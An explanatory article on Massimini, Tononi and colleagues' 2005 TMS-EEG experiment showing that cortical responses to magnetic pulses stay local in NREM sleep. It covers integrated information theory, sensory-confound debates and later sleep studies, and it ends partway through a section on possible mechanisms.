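# Massimini and colleagues' 2005 study of how cortical communication breaks down in sleep

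## Why consciousness fades while the sleeping brain stays active

In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (*Science*, 2005), Marcello Massimini, Giulio Tononi and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent brief magnetic pulses into the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, while volunteers lay awake and then fell asleep. When the volunteers were awake, a pulse set off a chain of activity that reached distant parts of the cortex, but in non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep it produced only a short local response. The experiment tested a theory of consciousness that Tononi had published the year before. The same technique later led to the perturbational complexity index, a number researchers use to assess consciousness without relying on behaviour.

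Massimini and colleagues investigated why consciousness can fade while the brain stays active. People woken from NREM sleep early in the night often report little or no experience. Yet during that sleep their cortical neurons keep firing, sensory signals still reach the cortex, and activity in distant areas stays synchronised.

### Sleep stages and the EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One neuron's signal is too weak to detect there, so an EEG trace shows the summed activity of large populations of neurons. Its waves are large when many neurons fire and fall silent together. Sleep researchers use the trace, along with eye movements and muscle tone, to divide sleep into stages. Non-rapid eye movement (NREM) sleep runs from stage 1, which is light sleep, to stages 3 and 4, the deepest in the scheme Massimini and colleagues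 used. Large slow waves dominate the trace in these deepest stages. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the trace looks much like that of waking, although the body is almost completely paralysed.

Recordings from mice in *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* show the neuronal activity behind these patterns. In waking and REM sleep, cortical neurons stay depolarised, with their voltage close to the threshold for firing, and they fire at different times, which keeps the EEG's amplitude low. In NREM sleep, they alternate more or less in unison between up-states, when they fire, and down-states, when they are silent. This produces slow waves of 0.5 to 4 cycles per second (Hz) at the scalp. A down-state lasts roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM*.

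Reports of experience follow sleep stages only loosely. People usually describe dreams when they wake from REM sleep, but dream-like experience also occurs in NREM sleep, especially at sleep onset and towards morning. As Tononi noted in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), people who report nothing on waking have typically been woken from stages 3 and 4 in the first half of the night. The question is therefore why consciousness fades in early, deep NREM sleep, not in sleep generally. Even then, a person who reports nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it on waking.

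### Activity, sensory input and synchrony

The simplest explanation, that the brain shuts down, conflicts with recordings from sleeping animals. Physiologists had expected a shutdown before they could record from single cells during sleep, but in the 1950s Herbert Jasper and colleagues found many cortical cells firing as actively in drowsy or sleeping animals as in alert ones. Steriade and colleagues (2001), in *Natural waking and sleep states*, later recorded from inside cortical neurons of cats and found that they fired as fast during the up-states of slow-wave sleep as in waking and REM sleep. "You cannot say that consciousness fades because the brain shuts off," Tononi said in the university's press release, *Deep sleep short-circuits brain’s grid of connectivity* (2005).

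Mean firing rates are lower in NREM sleep than in waking because the silent down-states pull the average down. In *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity*, the mean rate was higher in waking than in NREM sleep in every recording channel and every animal. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, found lower rates in NREM sleep in the visual cortex of mice and, less clearly, in the frontal cortex of rats. Tononi and Massimini's 2008 review, *Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?*, described mean rates in deep NREM sleep as comparable to those of quiet waking, which is somewhat too strong, but the cortex is still far from shut down. The average also doesn't track experience very well. In Onoda's rats, the frontal cortex fired less in REM sleep than in waking, even though people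 report vivid dreams from REM sleep.

Another explanation was that consciousness fades because sleep blocks the sensory input it depends on. But Tononi and Massimini pointed to evidence that sensory signals still reach the cortex in deep sleep. Dreams are also a problem for this explanation, since vivid experience continues in REM sleep while the brain receives very little input from the body. Tononi added that people whose retinas stop working in adulthood still have visual images and visual dreams, and that sleepers see nothing when an experimenter holds their eyes open and shows them images. Sensory input thus seems neither necessary nor sufficient for experience.

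Many researchers had proposed gamma activity (fast oscillations of roughly 30 Hz and above), or the synchrony of such oscillations between areas, as a signature of consciousness. Gamma was low in NREM sleep in some recordings. However, as Tononi and Massimini observed, some studies found it equally low in REM sleep, and it can be high under anaesthesia. Recordings from inside neurons also show gamma activity persisting through NREM sleep. These conflicting measurements leave gamma's role unsettled. Synchrony in slower rhythms is not a reliable sign of consciousness either, because it increases across the cortex in NREM sleep. Some seizures also show that synchronous firing is not sufficient for consciousness, since huge numbers of cortical neurons fire almost in unison while the person is unconscious.

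### Correlation and causal influence

Synchrony is a kind of correlation, and correlation between two brain areas does not show that either affects the other. Neuroscientists therefore distinguish functional connectivity, the correlation over time between activity in different areas, from effective connectivity, the ability of one group of neurons to change the firing of another.

Suppose area C sends the same fluctuating signal to areas A and B, and no fibres run between A and B. Each area's activity is C's signal plus random noise of its own. If the signal and the two sources of noise all have the same variance, half of the variance in each area comes from C, and the correlation between A and B is 0.5. Someone who only observed the two areas would find substantial functional connectivity. But stimulating A directly would have no effect on B, so the effective connectivity between them is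 zero.

The synchrony that survives in NREM sleep could come from some shared influence. Activity in different cortical areas might keep rising and falling together even after the areas have lost most of their ability to affect one another.

### The 2004 theory

Tononi cared about causal influence in particular because of his theory of consciousness, then called the information integration theory and now known as integrated information theory (IIT). In this theory, consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information. He based this claim on two features of experience, its variety and its unity.

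Tononi uses "differentiation" to mean that a conscious person has an enormous number of different possible experiences. The standard measure of this variety is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.59 bits. Tononi compared a person watching a screen that switches on and off with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, that beeps whenever the screen lights up. The photodiode has two states, so a beep carries one bit. The person who sees light is in one of a vast number of possible states, because the screen could have shown any frame of any film, and each would have produced a different experience.

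Having many possible states is not enough to make a system conscious. A digital camera chip with one million photodiodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, yet hardly anyone thinks that a camera is conscious. The photodiodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change its performance. The chip lacks integration, the causal interaction among parts that makes a system a single whole.

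To measure both properties together, Tononi imagined dividing a system into two parts, A and B, and replacing the outputs of A with random noise, so that A runs through all of its possible firing patterns. The *effective information* from A to B is the information that the two parts then share:

EI(A→B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(AB)

The noise in A is independent of B and of any source common to both, so any information A and B share must come from A's effect on B. Putting the noise into B instead gives the effective information from B to A, and the two values are added together. For example, if two on–off switches each copy the other's last state, one bit passes in each direction and the total is two bits. If the switches are disconnected, the total is zero.

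A larger system can be cut in two in many ways. Tononi defined Φ (the Greek letter phi) as the effective information across the weakest cut, where the two parts exchange the least information relative to what the smaller part could carry. Without that correction for size, the weakest cut would tend to be one that splits off a single element, because one element can carry little information. He called a set of elements a *complex* if its Φ is above zero and it does not lie inside a larger set with a higher Φ. According to the theory, the brain's main complex, the one with the highest Φ, is the substrate of consciousness, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness.

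Tononi illustrated the measure with simulated networks of eight elements, giving each network the same total amount of connectivity:

- When he arranged the connections into four independent modules, no information could cross between them. The network as a whole had a Φ of zero and fell apart into four small complexes of 20 bits each.
- When he spread the connections evenly, the elements formed one complex, but every element influenced the others in the same way. Different patterns in one half had much the same effect on the other half, and Φ was again only 20 bits.
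- A network in which every element could reach every other, but each through a different set of connections, had a Φ of 74 bits.

Tononi found the 74-bit network by searching for connections that raise Φ, so the comparison shows what Φ is sensitive to but is not independent evidence that it tracks consciousness. He looked for that evidence in neurology. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, yet damage to it does little to consciousness, and its patches work largely independently of one another. In a model with three such modules of eight elements each, every module had a Φ of 20 bits, while the whole network had only 5. He also modelled the surgical cutting of the fibres between the two hemispheres. A single complex of 72 bits split into two of 61 bits each, which matches the view that such patients have two separate streams of experience. The model hemispheres still received input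 from a common source below the cortex, but this gave them very little integrated information. These examples fit the theory, though neurologists knew the facts long before Tononi proposed it.

### From Φ to a prediction about sleep

Sleep allowed a new test, because the brain's anatomy stays the same overnight while consciousness comes and goes. But researchers could not measure Φ in a sleeper. The calculation has to consider every subset of elements and every way of cutting each subset in two, which gives (3ⁿ + 1)/2 − 2ⁿ combinations for n elements. That comes to 3,025 for the eight-element networks, about 1.7 billion for 20 elements and about 2 × 10²⁸ for 60. The human cortex has billions of neurons. An experimenter would also have to impose every possible firing pattern on each part in turn, and would first have to know whether the right elements are single neurons or larger groups. The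 obstacle remains. Onoda, using a later version of the theory with a different formula for Φ, limited each system to four elements.

A cruder prediction follows from the definition of effective information. Effective information between A and B is low if activity in A has little effect on B, or if its effect is strong but always the same. So if Φ collapses in early NREM sleep, Tononi and Massimini argue, the cortex should break down into causally independent modules, have fewer available states, or both.

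Tononi had already described a candidate mechanism in 2004, using simulations of part of the visual system that he was preparing with Sean Hill. In the model's waking mode, different disturbances produced different responses. In its sleep mode, the connections were the same but the network became bistable, meaning that it tended to flip between an up-state and a down-state. Any disturbance then produced the same all-or-none switch.

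The prediction had some weaknesses as a test. Tononi and Massimini gave it the wording above in 2008, after the experiment. Tononi did predict in 2004 that responses in sleep would become weaker or less differentiated, but he mentioned in the same paper that studies with magnetic stimulation were already under way. The prediction is also rather permissive, since it would be satisfied either by a response that stays local or by one that spreads everywhere in the same stereotyped form. Still, the result would have counted against the theory if the cortex in early NREM sleep had responded as widely and as variably as it does in waking.

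### Why the test needed direct stimulation

Recording alone can show only correlations in the sleeping brain. The prediction is about causes, so an experimenter has to disturb one part of the cortex and see what changes elsewhere. A sound or a touch would be the easiest disturbance, but sensory signals pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that may filter them differently in sleep. They also excite the brainstem systems that control arousal, and the person may notice them and react. Any of these effects could therefore explain a weak response to a sound in sleep. Stimulating the cortex directly avoids them.

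Animal experiments had come close to testing the theory. In the 1970s, Mircea Steriade and colleagues stimulated the fibres between the hemispheres of monkeys and found that the cortex responded differently in waking and sleep. But monkeys cannot say whether they were experiencing anything, so the theory had to be tested in people, and with healthy volunteers the experiment had to be done from outside the skull.

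Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head, which carries a current of several thousand amperes for about a millisecond. Its magnetic field passes through the scalp and skull and induces an electric current in the cortex, which makes neurons fire. Their fibres carry the signal to other areas, which become active if they are able to respond. EEG is fast enough to follow this spread from one millisecond to the next, but the pulse swamps an ordinary EEG amplifier, so researchers needed equipment that could withstand it.

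Risto Ilmoniemi and colleagues in Finland combined TMS with EEG (TMS-EEG) in 1997 and used it to trace activity from the stimulated spot to connected areas. The group's patent, *Method and apparatus for mapping cortical connections*, describes stimulating selected points on the cortex and measuring from the scalp how the evoked activity is distributed. TMS-EEG can show how far the effects of a pulse travel and whether they differ from place to place and from moment to moment, but it cannot give a value for Φ, because one pulse is a very small sample of the firing patterns in Tononi's definition. When the Wisconsin group took up the method, only a handful of machines in the world could stimulate a precise region of the brain from outside the skull while recording the response.

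## The 2005 experiment on waking and sleeping volunteers

Each of the six volunteers lay on a reclining chair with eyes closed and passed from waking into NREM sleep while Massimini and colleagues delivered magnetic pulses and recorded from 60 EEG channels. PubMed indexes *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* under "Male" but not "Female", so the volunteers were probably all men.

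### Where, how strongly and how often

The main target was the front part of the right premotor cortex, a region involved in planning movement. This area has extensive connections with other parts of the cortex, including its counterpart in the other hemisphere, so the response to a pulse there can spread along many routes. It is also convenient to stimulate because pulses there don't set off the scalp muscles, whose electrical signals can be far larger than the brain's.

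Massimini and colleagues used a magnetic resonance image (MRI) of each volunteer's brain to aim the coil and estimate the electric field it induced. The field peaked at 75 to 84 volts per metre (V/m) at the target, which was probably strong enough to activate cortical neurons. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international expert group (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), gives 50 to 70 V/m as usually enough in healthy people.

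Massimini and colleagues deliberately kept the pulses weak, at 90% of the motor threshold, which is the lowest intensity at which a pulse to the motor cortex reliably makes a muscle respond. A muscle twitch sends sensory signals back to the brain, and these can confound the EEG response, as Gordon, Metsomaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating the effects of TMS-related somatosensory inputs on TMS-evoked potentials*. The pulses came at random intervals of 2 to 2.3 seconds. Varying the interval makes it harder for a volunteer to anticipate the next pulse and helps ongoing brain rhythms cancel out when researchers average many responses.

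### The response in three states

In waking volunteers, the cortex under the coil responded about 15 milliseconds after the pulse. Fast waves of 20 to 35 Hz lasted for the first 100 milliseconds, and slower waves of 8 to 12 Hz followed until about 300 milliseconds. During this time the site of strongest activity kept moving. In one volunteer it shifted from the right premotor cortex to the left, to prefrontal areas in both hemispheres and to the right parietal cortex. Across the group it moved back and forth between premotor and prefrontal areas on both sides, and in some people it also reached the motor and posterior parietal cortex. Anatomists had already traced fibres from the premotor cortex to the opposite hemisphere and to prefrontal areas, so the activity appeared to travel along known connections.

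The pattern changed as soon as the volunteers entered stage 1. The response in the first 40 milliseconds grew by 50 to 85%, but the later waves weakened and faded into the background within 150 to 200 milliseconds. Activity still crossed to the matching premotor area in the other hemisphere within a few tens of milliseconds, but it did not last, and it did not reach the prefrontal or parietal cortex.

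In NREM sleep beyond stage 1, the first wave doubled in size and lasted longer. The fast waves disappeared. Only a slight rebound followed the first wave, between 80 and 140 milliseconds, and the response was over by 150 milliseconds. The strongest activity stayed at the stimulated site in all six volunteers.

The large first wave rules out the simplest explanation, that the pulses failed to excite the sleeping cortex. The neurons under the coil responded strongly, but their activity had no detectable effect elsewhere. Massimini and colleagues did not settle on a mechanism but suggested it could be a local down-state, a block in the thalamus or a change in the balance between excitation and inhibition.

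Massimini and colleagues also stimulated the parietal cortex in two volunteers, to check whether the result was specific to the premotor cortex. Activity again did not spread in NREM sleep. They called the sleeping response stereotypical because it took much the same form at either site, although this comparison rests on only two people.

The result also contrasts with findings on EEG coherence, a measure of synchrony, which persists or even increases between distant areas in NREM sleep. A researcher relying on coherence might have concluded that the sleeping cortex was at least as well connected as the waking one. However, Massimini and colleagues took the coherence findings from other researchers' recordings.

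### How the maps located the activity

Electrodes measure voltage on the scalp, and many different patterns of current in the cortex could produce the same voltages. To choose among them, Massimini and colleagues recorded the position of each electrode, aligned the positions with the volunteer's MRI and built a model of how currents in that person's cortex would appear at the scalp. In simplified form, the model is

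v = Lj + noise

where v is the list of measured voltages, j is the list of unknown currents across the cortex, and L describes how strongly each current affects each electrode. There are far more unknown currents than electrodes. Gordon and colleagues, for example, modelled 15,684 possible sources in a study with a 64-channel cap. The equation alone therefore has no unique solution.

Massimini and colleagues used a weighted minimum-norm method, which picks the currents that make the following quantity as small as possible:

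‖v − Lj‖² + λ‖Wj‖²

The first term is large if the currents fit the recorded voltages badly, and the second is large if the currents are large. The weights in W correct for differences between sources, such as their depth, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method therefore selects the weakest currents that fit the data reasonably well. This is a sensible criterion, but the real currents in the brain may not meet it, and the resulting images tend to be blurred. The images can support a claim that activity moved several centimetres, but they cannot show its exact path.

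Massimini and colleagues estimated currents for the group maps only when the overall response rose more than six standard deviations above its level before the pulse. At each of those moments they plotted only the strongest site, so the maps would not show weaker activity elsewhere. Their more detailed maps of one volunteer also left out any current below 80% of the maximum.

This matters more in sleep because the local response was larger. Suppose a distant area reached 90% of the strongest current in waking, enough to appear on the detailed map. If the local current doubled in sleep while the distant one stayed the same, the distant area would fall to 45% of the maximum and disappear from the map. The maps therefore show that the strongest activity stopped moving, but not that distant activity was completely absent.

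Averaging could also hide some activity. As Ziemann and colleagues explain, it preserves responses that occur at the same moment after every pulse and tends to cancel those whose timing varies. If activity still reached distant areas in sleep but at irregular times, much of it would drop out of the average. Neither problem affects the finding that the consistent response ended much sooner in sleep, because that is visible in the EEG traces without a map of the sources.

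### The sample and the missing reports

The sample was only six people, but the change was large and appeared in all of them, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The results give little evidence of how much people differ, or whether women and older people respond in the same way. One main site also cannot represent the whole cortex. The premotor area could lose its influence on other regions while another group of areas kept interacting, and the parietal recordings in two volunteers only partly address this possibility.

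The response's link to consciousness is less direct than its link to the pulse. Massimini and colleagues inferred from the volunteers' sleep stage, and from earlier studies of what people report on waking, that the sleepers were unconscious. Some sleepers may have been having experiences when a pulse arrived. In the volunteer whose responses they followed from waking into sleep, the NREM recordings came from stages 2 and 3, whereas reports of no experience are most typical of stages 3 and 4.

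People often have dream-like experiences as they fall asleep, but in stage 1 the response had already lost its later waves and no longer spread to prefrontal and parietal areas. If the volunteers were having such experiences during stage 1, then not every kind of experience requires a response that lasts 300 milliseconds and reaches those areas.

Falling asleep changes much besides connectivity, including the chemical signals from the brainstem that control arousal. The pulses showed that one area had lost its influence on others, but not that this loss made consciousness fade, because both might result from some other change. Massimini and colleagues proposed repeating the test in REM sleep as a check.

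### The click and the scalp sensation

Stimulating the cortex directly was meant to bypass the senses, but TMS also stimulates them. The coil clicks loudly when it discharges, and the pulse excites nerves in the scalp. Both produce brain responses that overlap with the response to direct stimulation. If these sensory responses made up part of the waking EEG, some of the difference between waking and sleep might reflect how the sleeping brain handles sound and touch.

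The 2005 team played masking noise through earphones to cover the click of each pulse and took steps to reduce the sensation on the scalp. The volunteers reported being unaware of the pulses.

Conde, Tomasevic and colleagues (2018), in *The non-transcranial TMS-evoked potential is an inherent source of ambiguity*, tested how well such precautions work. They stimulated a frontal and a parietal site in 17 healthy, awake people, with foam under the coil and masking noise of up to 95 decibels. They also gave a sham version, using a spacer to hold the coil away from the head and electrodes to deliver a small shock to the scalp. The sham reproduced the click and caused a similar sensation, but its electric field in the brain (about 22 V/m, compared with 79 to 94 V/m for real pulses) was too weak to make cortical neurons fire.

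Conde and colleagues found that real and sham pulses produced similar EEG responses. The two correlated across the scalp for nearly all of the time from 20 to 410 milliseconds after the pulse, least consistently near the stimulated site. Only one participant reported hearing no click, and the others rated its loudness between 1 and 8 out of 10. Conde and colleagues pointed out that the 2005 team had reported suppressing the click completely, whereas their own participants were asked to rate it after every condition. They also warned against comparing states of vigilance without a sensory control, since the brain's responses to sound and touch may also change with vigilance.

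Massimini was one of many researchers who signed a reply by Belardinelli, Biabani and colleagues (2019), *Reproducibility in TMS-EEG studies*. They argued that Conde's team had stimulated the cortex too weakly and masked the click poorly, so the sensory response dominated. The peak field was similar to that in earlier work, but the coil was only 45 millimetres across, compared with 70 to 90 in most of those studies, so it activated a smaller volume of cortex. Conde's team had also checked the size of the early response against an electrode on the forehead. The same responses were much smaller than intended when the team later measured them against the average of all electrodes.

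Belardinelli and colleagues pointed to studies with larger coils in which the response varied with the site and angle of stimulation, whereas a response to the click should not vary this way. They added that electrical stimulation inside the brain, which causes no click or scalp sensation, produces similar changes between states. But they accepted that sensory responses may have affected other TMS-EEG studies, including some of their own.

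Evidence from patients has not settled the matter. Olivia Gosseries and colleagues stimulated two unresponsive patients with severe brain damage. They found a response when the coil was over intact cortex but none when it was over destroyed cortex, even though the click was comparable. This suggests that the response came from the cortex under the coil. However, Conde and colleagues noted that one patient also had brainstem damage and the other had damage to the auditory and touch areas on both sides, so the patients may have lost the normal sensory response. That makes them a poor guide to healthy people who are awake.

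By 2026 the two camps were closer to agreement. Massimini, Belardinelli and three members of Conde's team co-wrote the review by Ziemann and colleagues. They recommend masking noise matched to the coil's click and a layer of foam, which together may keep people from noticing the click at some intensities, but they conclude that nobody has fully blocked the sensory input. They are also cautious about sham stimulation, because an electric shock to the scalp may not feel the same as a magnetic pulse, and subtracting the sham response assumes that the sensory part of the response is stable.

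The last part of the 2005 waking response, from 150 to 300 milliseconds, is the least certain to come from direct stimulation of the cortex. Sensory responses typically begin about 70 milliseconds after the pulse, with a negative peak near 100 and a positive one near 200. *Long-range neural activity evoked by premotor cortex stimulation*, a study that also stimulated the premotor cortex, found peaks at about 95 and 160 milliseconds with both real and sham pulses. Gordon and colleagues see little evidence that anything in the scalp EEG after 150 milliseconds comes from direct stimulation. The difference in duration between the waking and sleeping responses may therefore be partly sensory.

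The earlier part of the response is harder to attribute to sensation. In *Identifying site- and stimulation-specific TMS-evoked EEG potentials*, responses before about 80 milliseconds differed between sites and between real and sham pulses, even without masking noise. Much of the fast activity that disappeared in NREM sleep falls in that window, as does the spread to the other hemisphere that was still present in stage 1. Conde's team found similarities between responses to real and sham pulses from 20 milliseconds onwards, so the early response may also be partly sensory. But a sensory response alone would not easily explain a first wave that doubled in size and stayed under the coil. The breakdown is probably real, although its size in the 2005 recordings is uncertain.

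### Does the result favour integrated information theory?

The result fits Tononi's prediction well. The response in NREM sleep stayed local, which suggests a loss of integration, and was much the same at two different sites, which suggests a loss of differentiation. The university's press release, *Deep sleep short-circuits brain’s grid of connectivity*, presented this as support for the idea that consciousness depends on integrating information. The paper proposed only that impaired integration "may underlie" the fading of consciousness.

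The experiment did not measure integrated information (Φ). Φ depends on the weakest cut through a system, whereas a pulse to one area tests only how that area can affect the rest. A pulse to an area that drives five others through separate fibres would produce a widespread response, but the system would be poorly integrated if those five had no influence on one another or on the first area. Conversely, a local response shows that the stimulated area has little influence, but not that every other area is isolated too.

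The same gap affects the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the later measure of how hard the response to a pulse is to compress. PCI was inspired by the theory and is sensitive to both integration and differentiation, but it is calculated from the observed response and is not an estimate of Φ. A clinical review, *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, therefore goes too far in presenting PCI as a measure of the level of integrated information.

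Rival theories also predict a breakdown of communication. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections broadcasts it to all of them. This broadcast cannot happen if activity stays in the area where it starts. Farisco and Changeux (2023), in *About the compatibility between the perturbational complexity index and the global neuronal workspace theory*, argue that the index is broadly compatible with the workspace theory for this reason. Their argument also holds for the 2005 result, though Jean-Pierre Changeux is not a neutral judge because he helped to develop the workspace theory.

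Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Evidence E changes the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

P(IIT | E) / P(workspace | E) = [P(E | IIT) / P(E | workspace)] × [P(IIT) / P(workspace)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the 2005 result had a probability of 0.9 under integrated information theory and 0.8 under the workspace theory. The result would then shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.125. The factor would be 9 if integrated information theory were instead compared with a theory in which connectivity stays the same in sleep and the result had a probability of 0.1. The experiment is good evidence for theories that require distant areas to interact, but it hardly distinguishes between them.

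A different result might have helped decide between Tononi's theory and the workspace theory. If each pulse in NREM sleep had set off the same wave across the entire cortex, Tononi could have attributed unconsciousness to a loss of differentiation. Workspace theorists would have had more to explain, because activity would have spread widely without producing consciousness. Massimini and colleagues instead found a local response, which is consistent with both theories.

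The way researchers choose their experiments makes such agreement easy to miss. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of the field by Yaron and colleagues, who could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone. Supporters of different theories tend to run different kinds of experiment, and a finding that one group counts as support may never be compared with a rival theory's predictions.

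The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tried to avoid this by working with proponents of both theories to write down conflicting predictions before collecting data. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. The researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation in the back of the cortex that integrated information theory predicted, and they mostly failed to find the burst of activity that the workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Participants were awake throughout, so the study tested how the brain supports particular experiences, not why consciousness fades in sleep.

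## Later sleep studies from the scalp and from inside the brain

In 2005 Massimini and colleagues saw only a local response in NREM sleep, but they had used weak pulses and stimulated mainly one area. When they later used stronger pulses at other sites, the response sometimes spread further.

### Slow waves triggered by stronger pulses

If cortical neurons in NREM sleep tend to fall into a down-state after being activated, a strong enough pulse should silence a large part of the cortex at once and produce a full slow wave. Massimini, Ferrarelli, Esser and colleagues tested this in *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2007) and found that the responses grew with pulse intensity. The 2005 study had used pulses at 90% of the motor threshold. Over the sensorimotor cortex, pulses above 130% produced waves that met the usual criteria for spontaneous slow waves, according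 to a 2009 review by Massimini, Tononi and Huber, *Slow waves, synaptic plasticity and information processing*.

Strong pulses over the median parietal cortex, on the midline towards the back of the head, also triggered slow waves. Each wave ended in a positive rebound overlaid with spindles, bursts of 12 to 15 Hz activity typical of NREM sleep. Tononi and Massimini suggested that this site works well because it connects directly to many other cortical areas and to parts of the thalamus that project widely. A pulse there might excite much of the cortex at once and so push it into a down-state.

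The team delivered the pulses in blocks of 40, a little over a second apart, and each pulse triggered a slow wave. Slow-wave activity in the EEG rose up to eightfold locally and doubled over the whole scalp. In stage 2, the pulses could abruptly shift a sleeper into deep slow-wave sleep. They triggered no slow waves in waking, but they did during stretches of NREM sleep when the EEG was low in amplitude, so the cortex can be bistable even when the ongoing EEG doesn't show it.

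These waves began under the coil and spread over most of the cortex "like an oil-spot", as Massimini and colleagues put it, whereas the same pulse in waking activated a specific sequence of areas. In 2005 the team had described the response in NREM sleep as local, which suggests a loss of integration. After this finding, they described it as either staying local or spreading everywhere in much the same form, which suggests a loss of differentiation.

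The new account allows more than the old one, but it still rules out a response in NREM sleep that is both widespread and differentiated, and the team reported never seeing one. Their evidence that the global wave was unspecific came mainly from its shape and how it spread. They had not yet measured how varied the responses were.

A uniform wave is also harder for the global neuronal workspace theory to explain than the local response found in 2005. The theory's supporters could reply that such a wave is not a broadcast, because it carries little specific information and silences the areas it reaches.

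Stronger pulses also make a louder click, and sounds can set off large slow waves in a sleeping person. But the waves started under the coil, which suggests that the click was not the main cause.

### Responses in REM sleep

The 2005 paper proposed repeating the test in REM sleep. If the breakdown has to do with losing consciousness and not just with being asleep, the widespread response should return. In *Cortical reactivity and effective connectivity during REM sleep in humans*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2010) found that pulses in REM sleep set off widespread, differentiated activity similar to that in waking. In NREM sleep, the response again became local and stereotyped.

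This makes it unlikely that sleep itself, or a sleeper's failure to respond to the outside world, causes the breakdown. But REM sleep also differs from NREM sleep in ways other than dreaming. In REM sleep, the large slow waves disappear and the brainstem sends a different mix of chemical signals to the cortex. The response to a pulse might depend on these changes, whether or not the person is having an experience.

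### Comparing awakenings within NREM sleep

One way around this problem is to compare awakenings with and without a reported experience, using only NREM sleep. Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016), in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, did this with six participants over 29 nights. Up to 16 times a night, they waited for at least three minutes of NREM sleep, stimulated the medial parietal cortex, then woke the sleeper with an alarm and asked what had been going through their mind.

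Nieminen and colleagues kept 187 awakenings for analysis. In 78 the participants were sure they had experienced nothing, in 70 they described an experience, and in 39 they knew they had been experiencing something but could not recall what. The researchers counted the last two groups as conscious and compared the responses to pulses in the final 30 seconds before each awakening.

When participants reported no experience, the EEG showed a larger negative wave about 200 milliseconds after the pulse. The effect of the pulse on ongoing oscillations also ended sooner. To measure that effect, the team used the phase-locking factor:

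PLF(t) = |(1/N) Σₙ exp(iφₙ(t))|

Here N is the number of pulses and φₙ(t) is the phase of the oscillation, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle, at time t after pulse n. The PLF is 1 if the oscillation is at the same point after every pulse and close to 0 if the phases are random. Because the sample is finite, random phases still give an average PLF above 0, about 0.16 with 30 pulses, so researchers have to test whether a value is higher than chance would produce.

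In the alpha band (8 to 13 Hz), phase-locking lasted a median of 159 milliseconds when participants reported no experience and 190 when they reported one, compared with 226 in waking. Nieminen and colleagues found no significant difference in the other three bands they tested. Longer dream reports tended to go with smaller negative waves, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation.

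In a control analysis, Nieminen and colleagues found no difference between awakenings with and without experience in the responses to pulses from 2 to 2.5 minutes earlier, which supports a link to the moment of awakening. But a brief change in the depth of sleep could also explain this result. The recordings came from both stage 2 and stage 3, and the sleepers may have been more deeply asleep just before they reported nothing. Nieminen and colleagues acknowledged that NREM sleep is not uniform and that the response depends partly on the slow wave under way when the pulse arrives.

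The statistics are also fragile. The alpha result had a p-value of 0.028 in a one-tailed test, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four bands. One participant's responses did not follow the pattern seen in the others, so the team increased the strength of that person's pulses after the fourth night and analysed only the later nights. They suspected that the first pulses had been too weak to trigger slow waves. That may be right, but choosing the data this way makes agreement among the six participants less informative.

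The click may also have contributed, because sensory responses also have a peak near 200 milliseconds. The team had masked the click and excluded one volunteer who still showed a response to it.

Participants reported an experience in 58% of the awakenings, even though all the pulses came in NREM sleep. A typical NREM response is therefore not enough to show that a particular sleeper is unconscious. This also weakens the 2005 experiment's assumption that sleep stage could substitute for a participant's report.

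Lee, Baird and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the same recordings in *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep*, so their results are not an independent replication. They measured phase-locking between pairs of electrodes, whereas Nieminen and colleagues had measured it across pulses. At low frequencies, electrodes were more strongly synchronised when participants reported no experience. The synchrony was also more clustered, meaning that two electrodes synchronised with a third were more likely to be synchronised with each other. In all six participants, delta-band (1 to 4 Hz) clustering over the parietal cortex was higher when they reported no experience. In the alpha and beta bands, some pairs of electrodes were more strongly synchronised when participants reported an experience.

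Lee and colleagues also calculated Granger causality, which is high when the past of one signal improves predictions of another beyond what that other signal's own past allows. They found no significant difference between awakenings with and without experience, either from front to back or from back to front, but with six participants they could easily have missed one. In the delta band, for instance, the front-to-back value averaged 0.25 without experience and 0.15 with it, but it varied widely between people.

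Neither measure directly tests effective connectivity. Granger causality measures whether one signal helps predict another, which can also happen when something else influences both. Lee and colleagues noted that activity from a single source in the brain can also reach many scalp electrodes at once, which distorts both measures.

### From a pulse to an OFF-period

None of these scalp studies could show what stops the response in NREM sleep. The three mechanisms that Massimini and colleagues had suggested in 2005 would each stop it in a different way:

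- **A local down-state.** When cortical neurons fire in NREM sleep, potassium currents build up and push them into silence. The more active the neurons have been, the stronger these currents become.
- **A block in the thalamus.** In sleep, thalamic neurons may answer a signal from the cortex with a single burst and then go through a long period of inhibition, which would interrupt any route that passes through them.
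- **A shift towards inhibition.** The balance between excitation and inhibition may change in sleep so that activity dies out before it can spread.

The team favoured the down-state as the explanation but did not rule out the others. The 2009 review still included a local increase in inhibition as a possible explanation. *Breakdown of Effective Connectivity During Slow Wave Sleep* (Esser, Hill and Tononi, 2009) used a large-scale computer model to investigate a possible gate within the cortex itself.

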